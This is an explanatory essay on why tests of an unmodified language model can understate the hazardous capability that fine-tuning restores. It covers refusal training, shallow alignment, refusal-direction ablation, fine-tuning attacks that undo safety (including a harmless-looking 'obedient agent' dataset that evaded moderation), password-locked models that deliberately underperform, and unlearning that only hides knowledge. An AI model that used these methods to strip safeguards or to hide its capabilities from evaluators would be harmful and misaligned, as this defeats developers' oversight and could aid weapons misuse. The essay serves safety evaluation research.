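# Why tests of an unmodified model can understate the hazardous capability that fine-tuning brings out

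## What a test of the unmodified model is meant to predict

A large language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on far less data than the original training took. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write better clinical notes, but someone else might do it to get help with a pathogen. So before developers release a new model, they want to know how much it could help with biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks, both as it is and after a little more training.

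Testing an unmodified model shows what it does now. The only fully direct way to learn what it could do after fine-tuning is to fine-tune it and test it again, which is expensive. The usual substitute is to test the unmodified model and treat the result as a forecast. Any measurement used this way is a pre-fine-tuning signal. However, developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and sometimes to lose hazardous knowledge, and a model can also deliberately underperform. Each of these can lower the test result while leaving in the weights what fine-tuning would build on. Suppression is a change of this kind, which stops a model from showing a capability without removing what the capability depends on.

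### Why developers want a forecast

Developers need this prediction to decide whether to publish a model's weights and whether to let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the developer's servers. Once the weights are published, anyone can download and retrain the model, and the developer cannot take it back. If the model stays on its servers, the developer can screen the training data and withdraw a fine-tuned model, but it still has to decide what to allow before it has seen most of the fine-tuning jobs.

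*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) studies the risks of releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model of 2025. It criticises other developers for estimating the possible harm from such releases by how often the model refused unsafe prompts. Refusal rates describe the model as released, but a determined attacker will modify it. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect expert data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing time. They did this only for gpt-oss and say they lacked the capacity to do it for every model they compared it with, so the comparison understates what the other models could do after similar fine-tuning. If OpenAI lacked the capacity, a smaller laboratory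 or a government institute probably does too.

Testing by fine-tuning is harder when there are many models to test. Training produces many checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model at successive stages. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model of 501 billion parameters whose developers saved a full checkpoint every 250 steps in pretraining and every 2 steps in the largest reinforcement learning run. They saved these to recover from crashes, and nobody would audit them all. But a developer who wants to know when a hazard appeared in training, or which of several candidates to release, has to examine more than one model. Fine-tuning each model on every combination of dataset and training settings adds more runs. With, say, 20 checkpoints, 10 datasets and 5 training settings, an exhaustive check takes 1,000 fine-tuning runs. In *DANGERLENS*,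 Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) give the large number of possible runs as a reason to inspect a model's internals before any further training.

Roger and Greenblatt's post on hidden capabilities makes a more hopeful argument for forecasting. They point out that estimating a capability may be considerably easier than eliciting it, which means getting an AI to perform a task competently without a huge amount of additional training. An evaluator can sometimes estimate a capability without eliciting it, by looking at a similar domain where elicitation is easy, extrapolating from smaller models, or using a proxy, such as multiple-choice questions, whose relation to real performance is known. But if researchers established that relation on ordinary models, it is not guaranteed to hold for a model that its developer has trained to do badly on the proxy.

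### How people fine-tune

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the trainer supplies worked correct answers, called demonstrations, and adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. RL needs only a way to recognise a good answer, not worked examples, but it cannot strengthen behaviour that the model never produces. Low-rank adapters, which Hu and colleagues proposed in 2021, let attackers and evaluators alike do either kind of training while learning far fewer numbers. The trainer freezes a weight matrix *W* and learns a correction *BA*, the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with *W + BA*. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 16, that means learning 131,072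 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or less than 1%.

### Three benchmarks and what they measure

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version with 4,157 questions that cost more than $200,000 to develop. The set that researchers now use is somewhat smaller, with about 1,270 questions in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026). The questions cover precursors to the dangerous material, closely related topics and components of it, but deliberately leave out the material itself. Experts also removed whatever they judged too sensitive to publish. The model's answer is taken to be whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it assigns the highest probability, so it cannot decline to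 answer. Guessing scores 25%.

Li and colleagues caution that a model with a high score may know the facts but still be unable to combine them into the steps that a weapon requires. They are more confident about low-scoring models, which they write "likely lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use". This is a reasonable inference for a model that nobody has tampered with, but it is much weaker for one model in their own paper. They applied unlearning, which is training meant to remove chosen knowledge, to the open model Zephyr-7B, and its biology score fell from 65.5% to 29.3%. They also report that their method does not prevent people who hold the weights from training the hazardous information back in.

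The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, is closer to laboratory work. Its multiple-choice questions describe problems that come up in virology experiments, and the test-taker has to identify what went wrong. More than one option can be right. Human experts average 22% on the original version, which includes images. Wallace and colleagues used the 101 questions that need no image. With so few questions, a score near 22% has a standard error of about 4 points, so small differences between models on this subset mean little.

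HarmBench measures something else. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, collected 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them in text and 110 involving images, and a standard way to test whether a model will carry them out. For a behaviour *y* and *N* prompts *x*₁ … *x*ₙ designed to bring it out (with *n* = *N*), the attack success rate is

ASR = (1/*N*) Σ *c*(*f*(*xᵢ*), *y*)

where *f*(*xᵢ*) is the model's reply and *c* is a classifier that returns 1 if the reply exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. For most behaviours, a clear attempt is enough to count. If the request is for a program that secretly records keystrokes, a reply with broken code still scores 1. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule on purpose, to keep the strength of a model's safeguards apart from its skill.

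### Exhibiting, possessing and hiding a capability

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) studies models trained to perform well only when a prompt contains a password, and it offers a useful definition of the loose term "capability". By its definition, a model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the capability. If the task is to translate single French words into English, telling the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not.

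A capability is hidden from an evaluator if some reasonable prompt would bring it out but the evaluator does not know which. The same capability can therefore be hidden from an outside auditor and obvious to the developer who chose the password that unlocks it. An evaluator can almost never prove that a model lacks a capability, because a prompt they haven't tried might bring it out.

Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as possessing a capability if a user could get it by prompting, or if the model, were it misaligned, could draw on it by itself. They acknowledge that this definition excludes capabilities that no reasonable prompt brings out but that fine-tuning could easily elicit. The definition is sensible for a model that people can reach only through a chat window, but it is too narrow for a decision about open weights or customer fine-tuning, because the people of concern can then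 train the model as well as prompt it.

### Understatement

Fine-tuned capability fills the gap. Write *b* for a budget of data, training steps and compute, and *C(b)* for the best score that a model reaches on a test after fine-tuning within that budget. Write *S* for the score of the unmodified model on the same test. Then

*U(b) = C(b) − S*

is the understatement: how far the test of the unmodified model falls short of what a fine-tuner with budget *b* could reach.

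*U(b)* is never negative, because a budget permits doing no fine-tuning at all, although a particular run of fine-tuning may well make a model worse. *U(b)* also never shrinks as *b* grows. *C(b)* is the best result over all recipes that fit the budget, and any real evaluator tries only some of them, so the measured understatement is a lower bound, apart from sampling noise. A claim that a model "gains little from fine-tuning" is meaningful only if it specifies how much fine-tuning, and on what.

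Suppose two models each score 26% on the biology questions of WMDP. With about 1,270 questions, the standard error is around 1.2 points, so neither score is distinguishable from guessing. The first model never learned the material, while the second learned it before its developer suppressed that knowledge. An evaluator then gives both models the same short training, after which the first scores 30% and the second 62%. If we treat these as the best scores within the budget, *U(b)* is 4 points for the first model and 36 for the second.

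Correcting for guesses makes the contrast starker. If a model knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. On that assumption, both models appeared to know about 1% of the answers before training. Afterwards the first appears to know about 7% and the second about 49%. No reading of the two original scores, however careful, could have told the models apart. The forecast needs some further signal, or some knowledge of what the developer did to each model. (How much of such a gain is recovered knowledge and how much is newly taught is a separate question, and the subtraction alone does not settle it.)

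### Willingness and ability

A harmful request can fail to get a useful answer because the model declines or because its answer is wrong. Let *w* be the share of requests that the model attempts, and *a* the share of those attempts that are right. On a test that gives no credit for refusals,

*S = w × a*.

In another invented example, a model attempts 5% of requests and gets 60% of its attempts right, so it scores 3%. If fine-tuning removes the refusals and changes nothing else, and the refused questions were no harder than the others, the score rises to 60%. The original test therefore understated the fine-tuned model's score by 57 percentage points, even though the model's ability did not change.

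Wallace and colleagues saw nearly the extreme case in one of their biology tests, a set of long-form questions on the stages of creating a biological threat. Human experts score about 20% on it, and the released gpt-oss scored 0 because it refused. When *w* is zero, *S* is zero for any *a*, so this score gave no information about the model's knowledge of biology. After fine-tuning, the model scored above the expert baseline. Wallace and colleagues attribute the gains across their biology tests partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to greater ability. In cybersecurity, the original model never refused on their tests, and further training changed its scores on professional-level challenges by no more than the margin of error. I read this as the ordinary case in which a forecast works, because nothing was suppressed and the first score was close to what their training could reach.

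Many experiments on fine-tuning measure only *w*. Yang and colleagues, for instance, define a model's gain as its attack success rate on HarmBench after training on *q* harmful examples minus the rate before. This has the same form as *U(b)*, but it measures the rise in the model's readiness to attempt requests, and a model can become fully compliant while remaining useless to an attacker. Attack success rates do sometimes depend on ability. HarmBench counts a request for copyrighted text as successful only if the reply contains the actual passage, and the largest models had higher success rates on these requests. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that smaller models couldn't reproduce the text.

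Fine-tuning can also raise *w* while lowering *a*. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that fine-tuned models can answer safety prompts incoherently, and that automated judges are unreliable on such answers. A high attack success rate after fine-tuning may therefore include many incoherent answers. The instructions in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) address this by directing an AI auditor to check whether a fine-tuned model refuses and, if it doesn't, whether its replies are specific and convincing enough to cause harm.

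The same caution applies to forecasts. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) presents a method for predicting, without any training, how often a model will behave unsafely after fine-tuning on a given dataset. For the model Qwen3-14B and one harmless-looking dataset, the method predicted a rate of 52.10%. The real rate rose from 40.75% before fine-tuning to 44.85% after it. The method got the direction right but predicted a rise nearly three times as large as the real one. Even a perfect prediction of how often a model behaves unsafely would not show how good its unsafe answers were.

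The signals that researchers can take from an unmodified model differ in which of the two they bear on:

- A benchmark score, such as accuracy on WMDP, counts right answers and bears mainly on ability.
- A refusal rate or an attack success rate counts how often the model declines or attempts harmful requests, and bears on willingness.
- A best score over many prompts, including prompts with worked examples, approximates what the model possesses in Greenblatt and colleagues' sense.
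- A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt; the one in *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) estimates, before the first word of a reply, whether the reply will be harmful.
- A vocabulary readout turns activations from the middle of the network into words, as when Yang and colleagues count how many of the top 20 candidates name harmful goals or means while the model refuses.
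- An extrapolation estimates ability on the hazardous task from results on related tasks or on smaller models.

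## How refusal training hides what a model can do

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It comes after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and acquires most of its knowledge. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model, and it often answers harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, and the chat version, which Meta had trained to refuse, gave none. If the chat version still has the knowledge the base model used to answer, its score of zero poorly predicts what fine-tuning would bring out.

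### What the training rewards

The simplest kind of refusal training is supervised. Each example pairs a harmful request *x* with a refusal *r*, and training lowers the loss

*L* = − Σ log π(*rₜ* | *x*, *r*₁ … *rₜ*₋₁)

Here π is the probability the model gives to the next token (a word or piece of a word) after the request and the part of the refusal already written. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely, but it has no term for whether the model could still answer the question. A model that can answer but refuses can therefore reach the same loss as a model that could never answer.

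Developers usually add training on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward learned from human judgements scores the model's own answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works from pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. With DPO the harmful answer *h* does enter the loss, which might seem to give training a reason to attack the knowledge itself. But the probability of a whole answer is a product:

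π(*h* | *x*) = π(*h*₁ | *x*) × π(*h*₂ … *hₙ* | *x*, *h*₁)

Qi and colleagues point out that training can reduce this product to zero by reducing only the first factor to zero. The second factor could still be 1, and the model would then write out the entire harmful answer if anything got it past the first token.

RLHF has a similar gap. Once a model opens every reply to a harmful request with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful continuation for training to penalise. Human-written examples don't fill this gap, because people don't naturally write replies that start to explain how to build a bomb and then break off to refuse.

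Training also favors keeping the knowledge, because developers train the same weights to be helpful. Much of the knowledge needed for a dangerous answer in virology is also needed for a permitted answer about vaccines. Deleting it would raise the loss on the helpful examples without lowering it on the refusals.

### A change in the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues call the result shallow safety alignment. To measure it, they took the 330 harmful instructions and had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, write a harmful answer *y* to each. They then fed the same answers, token by token, to a chat model and to its base model, and compared the two models' predictions at each position *k*:

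*D*ₖ = Σᵥ π_chat(*v* | *x*, *y*₁ … *yₖ*₋₁) log [π_chat(*v* | *x*, *y*₁ … *yₖ*₋₁) / π_base(*v* | *x*, *y*₁ … *yₖ*₋₁)]

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models make the same predictions and grows as their predictions differ more. Suppose that at the first position the base model gives a refusing token a probability of 5% and the chat model gives it 95%, with the remainder on one other token. The divergence is then about 2.65 (in natural logarithms). If at the fiftieth position one model gives the next harmful token 60% and the other gives it 62%, the divergence is less than 0.001. For both the Llama and the Gemma models tested, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later.

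Two further experiments support this reading. When Qi and colleagues made the Llama base model begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% without any safety training. A base model has already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues. When they started the chat model's reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases. With forty tokens, it did so in 57.0%.

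*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation for the pattern, under certain assumptions about the training data. It shows that when training starts from a base model, the first gradient updates come mainly from the early positions in the response, because the rest of a refusal follows from its opening. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) likewise attributes the pattern to a training signal that is strong at the start of a response and weakens as the response continues.

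Current training methods make refusals shallow, but developers can change this. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 256 artificial examples, many of which begin with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. Harmful continuations after five planted tokens fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a staged form of preference training that suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO, averaged over three models. Although Qi and colleagues' model became more resistant to planted openings, it remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data, with a lower attack success rate than the original model in several cases.

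### One direction in the activations

The other account of shallowness concerns the network's internal activations. At each layer, a model's activations for a token form a list of thousands of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a single direction in this space that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they erased this direction from the activations, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it to the activations, the models refused harmless requests. For example, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous".

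On HarmBench, the edited Llama-2 7B carried out 79.9% of the harmful behaviours with no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation), but only 22.6% with its default one, which contains explicit safety guidelines. Qwen models scored about the same with or without a system prompt. An evaluator who leaves Llama's default prompt in place would therefore underestimate what someone who has the weights, and can remove the prompt, could get the model to do.

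Later work suggests that the single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusals and finds a distinct direction for each. The directions for safety refusals are closer to one another than to those for refusing requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews two other findings that complicate the single-direction account. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each mediate refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, so a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

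None of these corrections suggests that refusal training erases what the model knows. Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof, say the direction may represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal, and warn that the finding may not hold for larger or proprietary models.

### How little fine-tuning it takes

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) gave the first widely known numbers on undoing refusals. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, going through the examples five times. They then tested the models on 330 other harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5, counting only a 5 as harmful. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, used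 similar fine-tuning on a much larger model, with low-rank adapters on one GPU. They withheld their training data and the number of examples to keep others from repeating the work.

| Source | Model | Further training | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | Harmful answers | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 harmful examples | Harmful answers | 1.8% | 91.8% |
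| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 10 harmful examples | Harmful answers | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 100 harmful examples | Harmful answers | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca, a harmless dataset | Harmful answers | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Undisclosed number of harmful examples | Refusals | 95% | 0.6% |

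Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20, and the same attack on Llama took five updates to the weights. Lermen and colleagues spent under $200, including the cost of generating their data, and refusals on their 783 questions fell from 744 to 5.

A customer who fine-tunes a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals without meaning to. Screening the data may not catch a customer who weakens them deliberately, either. Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples that trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to call itself an "absolutely obedient agent" and to follow innocent instructions. The examples contained nothing toxic, and none of the moderation tools the researchers tried flagged them. After ten passes, the model gave harmful answers to 87.3% of the test instructions.

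In their 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues tracked one such attack step by step. Llama-2-7B-Chat started at 1.5% harmful answers and reached 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Its predictions changed most over the first few tokens, where refusal training had also made its change. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on moving the first five tokens, harmful answers ended at 4.6% instead of 88.9%. This is good evidence that much of the attack's effect comes from changing the opening tokens. The penalty works as a defence only where the developer runs the fine-tuning, since anyone who holds the weights can leave it out.

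Work on newer models has given much the same result. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) reports that fine-tuning open models on 55 harmful requests with detailed answers sharply reduced refusals. The fine-tuning was meant to approximate the helpful-only versions that developers keep in-house. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) removed the safeguards of Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models with little computation, and OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss removed refusals in the same way. *TamperBench*, by Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026), is a benchmark for systematically testing how well safety training survives fine-tuning and other tampering. These replications concern open-weight models. For the strongest closed models, outsiders can test only what the developer's fine-tuning service permits, so the main evidence is the developer's own results.

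### Why refusals give way so quickly

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, try to explain the speed of these reversals. They track the probability that a model gives a safe answer and derive how one small step of supervised fine-tuning changes it. Their full formula sums over every position in a response and includes a matrix for how training on one piece of text affects predictions on another. The idea is visible in a simple case with one position, where training on a token changes only that token's score and safe and unsafe answers begin with different tokens. Let *q* be the probability of a safe answer. Let *sᵢ* be the probability of token *i* among the safe answers, *uᵢ* its probability among the unsafe ones, and *pᵢ* its share in the new training data. Then

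change in *q* ∝ *q*(1 − *q*) × (rebound + drive)

rebound = −*q* Σ *sᵢ*² + (1 − *q*) Σ *uᵢ*²

drive = Σ (*sᵢ* − *uᵢ*) *pᵢ*

The drive is the effect of the new data, which is negative if the data resemble the model's unsafe answers and positive if they resemble its safe ones. The rebound depends only on the model's present state. When *q* is high, as it is in a strongly aligned model, the rebound is usually negative and pushes the model to become less aligned as soon as someone trains it on other data.

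The strength of that pressure depends on the sums of squares, which measure how narrow the answers are. If every refusal opens with the same token, Σ *sᵢ*² is 1. If refusals spread evenly over ten openings, it is 0.1. For a model that is safe 95% of the time and whose unsafe answers spread over ten openings, the rebound is about −0.945 with a single stock refusal and −0.09 with ten refusal openings, a tenfold difference. Stock phrases are common in practice. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to Qi and colleagues' harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

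The factor *q*(1 − *q*) is small when *q* is near 1 or near 0, so the formula also suggests that change is slow at first, fast in the middle and slow at the end. The step-by-step figures above roughly fit this pattern, but four readings from one run are weak evidence.

Huang and colleagues tested the broader predictions by training base models to be safe and then reversing the training. The models fell back to their starting level of safety within a few steps, however long the safety training had lasted. Models trained on a fixed refusal template lost their safety faster than models trained on varied refusals, even when the second round of training used only the harmless Alpaca data. Conversely, a little benign training repaired models that had learned to misbehave.

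Training a behaviour away can leave a model quicker to relearn it. In a three-stage experiment, Huang and colleagues trained models on a behaviour, trained it away until the models scored about the same as at the start, and then trained it back in. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the behaviour returned. They call this rehearsal priming, and they conclude that nobody should audit alignment by behaviour alone. The result complicates forecasting because two models with matching scores can respond to further training at different speeds, depending on their training history.

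Huang and colleagues limit their theory to supervised fine-tuning on limited data, and they assume that the way training on one text affects another stays roughly stable throughout. It is unclear whether the theory holds at industrial scale, and it has not yet been extended to DPO and RLHF, though developers use both to train refusals. The experiments used models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the safety tests used only Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Huang and colleagues could not measure the theory's two forces directly at that size, so they claim only that the results are consistent with the theory. The theory also covers only how fast the behaviour changes, not how good the answers are once the refusals are gone.

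### What refusals do to a score

Suppose a test of hazardous knowledge has 100 questions, and the model refuses 40 and answers 45 of the other 60 correctly. An evaluator who marks refusals as wrong reports a score of 45%, while one who leaves them out reports 75%.

The 45% is accurate as a measure of ability only if the model would have failed all 40 questions it refused. If it knew every answer, the true figure would be 85%. If the questions have four options and the model could only guess, it would get about 10 of them right and reach 55%.

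The 75% figure is right only if the model would do equally well on the questions it refused and the ones it attempted. But a model refuses questions that sound dangerous, and those may also be the more specialised ones. If it would get half of the refused questions right, its overall score would be 65%. If they are textbook material that it knows well, 75% is too low. Without answers to those 40 questions, the evaluator can only report a range from 45% to 85%, along with the number of refusals.

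Marking refusals as wrong also distorts comparisons between versions of a model. The next version might have the same knowledge but refuse 60 of the questions. If it still answers three quarters of the rest correctly, its score falls from 45% to 30%, and a developer could mistake this for a loss of hazardous knowledge.

How much refusal affects WMDP results depends on the question format. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B all 3,668 WMDP questions, both in the original multiple-choice format and as open-ended questions without the options. Llama refused about 10% of the time on the open-ended version, and Qwen about 1%. In multiple choice, the models were free to decline, because the researchers counted a refusal whenever the most likely next token was anything other than A, B, C or D. The models almost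 never declined, even on questions that Llama refused in most of its ten open-ended runs.

The models also answered the refused questions correctly about as often as the others, so the assumption behind the 75% figure would have been roughly right in this case. Checking whether it holds elsewhere requires a second format in which the model does answer.

Multiple-choice questions draw fewer refusals mostly because the prompt tells the model to reply with a single letter. Epifantsev and colleagues took 154 questions that Llama usually refused when they were open-ended but answered correctly in multiple choice. When the prompt showed the options without that instruction, the probability that the reply opened like a refusal was about 0.5. Adding the instruction cut it to about 0.05. Inside the network, the multiple-choice prompts sat close to harmless prompts along the refusal direction, while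 the open-ended versions of the same questions sat about three times as far along it. Disabling the components that select the answer letter raised refusals from under 1% to about 5% in Llama but did not raise them in Qwen. Both models are small, and the study used only one benchmark, WMDP.

Refusals do little to distort a multiple-choice WMDP score on an ordinary chat model, and the score measures knowledge much better than a refusal rate does. But picking the right option is easier than writing the answer unaided. Open-ended tests come closer to measuring what an attacker needs, though refusals distort their results.

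### Whether the restored answers are any good

A model that stops refusing may still not be dangerous, because its answers may be wrong. The attack may have damaged the model, or the model may never have been able to answer correctly. Most of the experiments above measured only how often models comply, not whether their answers were correct.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) gives the strongest reason to doubt that a jailbroken model shows its full capability. It measures accuracy on questions with known answers, including WMDP biology questions and mathematics problems, after a jailbreak has defeated a model's refusals. The tax is the accuracy lost relative to the model without the refusals. In one example, a model primed with 100 question-and-answer pairs to break down its refusals gave a detailed solution whose reasoning was wrong. The tax stayed comparably high across Llama 3.1 models with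 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

Methods that alter the weights have often cost less. Erasing the refusal direction left most general abilities about where they were, as Arditi and colleagues found when they tested the largest model in each family. The changes, in percentage points, were:

| Model | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
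| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell every time. Arditi and colleagues note that its questions, in categories such as conspiracies and stereotypes, are close to ones a model might refuse, so some of the drop may come from the missing refusals. Fine-tuning gave similar results in Lermen and colleagues' experiment, where the 70B model's MMLU score went from 0.62 to 0.63.

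General benchmarks address only part of the objection. They rule out broad damage to the model, but the original model never refused their questions, so they don't test the knowledge behind the refusals. The fine-tuning on 55 harmful requests gives more direct evidence. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* found that the models kept their multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP chemistry while refusing far fewer open-ended questions on the same subject. The models therefore had the knowledge both before and after fine-tuning, at least well enough to recognise the right option. The paper expresses less confidence in its open-ended accuracy scores as a measure of dangerous capability.

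*The Safety Gap Toolkit* reports that removing refusals by fine-tuning could reduce the quality of a model's responses, while erasing the refusal direction did not. A poor answer after one attack is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, since an attacker can try another method. Neither method necessarily helps with a model that underperforms without refusing. The paper also reports that the gap between dangerous capability before and after safeguards were removed widened as models grew, so tests that leave refusals in place understate dangerous capability most in the largest models.

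## How unlearning lowers test scores without removing knowledge

After refusal training, a model's score on the multiple-choice WMDP test still roughly reflects what it knows. Unlearning lowers that score, often to the 25% expected from guessing. In most experiments on language models, though, a little more training has brought back a good part of the knowledge, so a score at chance may not mean the knowledge is gone.

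Almost every method starts from two collections of text. The forget set holds examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set holds ordinary text on which the model should behave as before. Training then minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

*L* = α *L*_forget + γ *L*_retain

The main families of method differ in the first term.

### What each method pushes, and where

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards. Ordinary training makes a text *y* more likely after a prompt *x*, and gradient ascent makes it less likely by minimising

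*L*_forget = log π(*y* | *x*)

This loss has no lower bound, so training can always reduce it further by making the text less likely. Without a strong retain term, the model eventually breaks down.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) adds a brake. It resembles the preference training that developers use for refusals, but keeps only the rejected answer, and it compares the model with a frozen copy π₀ of its earlier self:

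*L*_forget = −log σ(−β log [π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)])

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Differentiating the loss shows that training pushes log π down with strength β σ(β log [π/π₀]). This strength is β/2 at the start and falls towards zero as the text becomes less likely.

Most of the push to unlearn a passage can disappear while the model still predicts the passage quite well. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, used β = 0.0225 to unlearn hazardous biology. If π is the probability of a whole passage, the push at that setting drops to a fifth of its starting strength once the passage's log probability has fallen by about 98. Over a 500-token passage, that makes each token only about 18% less likely on average.

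Representation misdirection acts on the activations instead of the output. Its best-known form is RMU, the method with which Li and colleagues brought Zephyr-7B's biology score down to 29.3%. The trainer picks a layer of the network and a target vector *v*, usually a long vector in a fixed random direction. With *h* for the activations at that layer and *h*₀ for those of a frozen copy, the loss is

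*L* = α ‖*h*(*x*_forget) − *v*‖² + γ ‖*h*(*x*_retain) − *h*₀(*x*_retain)‖²

The first term moves the activations for hazardous text towards *v*, and the second keeps the activations for ordinary text from changing. The later layers then receive something close to noise whenever the topic is hazardous.

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, tested a close variant that adds the random vector to the original activations. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions fell from 54.4% to 25.6%, while its score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, fell only from 58.4% to 55.9%. Mistral-7B's WMDP accuracy fell from 55.7% to 25.5%, and its MMLU score fell by 6 points.

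They then replaced the random direction with one that tracks truthfulness. WMDP accuracy still fell, to 28.2% on Zephyr and 25.0% on Mistral, and both models improved on TruthfulQA. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the truthfulness direction, so two nearly unrelated targets lowered WMDP accuracy by about the same amount. Moving the activations away from where the later layers can use them seems to be enough to lower the score.

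### Why a score near 25% satisfies the objective

A WMDP score depends only on which of four letters the model makes most likely. Any change that stops the model from connecting the question to the right letter will bring the score to about 25%, whether the change deletes the fact or only keeps the model from retrieving it. The losses above don't distinguish these two cases either. Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of particular texts, and RMU changes the activations at one layer. None of them has a term that penalizes a model for being able to relearn the facts faster than a model that never knew them.

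The retain term also limits how thorough the removal can be. A developer wants the model's other abilities to survive, and the easiest way to achieve this is to change the weights as little as possible. Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, derive a consequence. Let *M* be the amount by which unlearning raises the loss on the forget set, ρ the distance that the weights move, and Λ a limit on how quickly the slope of that loss can change from place to place. Then the slope κ at the unlearned model satisfies

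κ ≥ *M*/ρ − Λρ

When *M* is 4 and Λ is 0.5, the slope is at least 1 if the weights move a distance of 2, and at least 3.5 if they move a distance of 1. The slope is therefore steep at an unlearned model whose weights stay close to the original's, and a small change to the weights in the downhill direction brings back much of the unlearned text.

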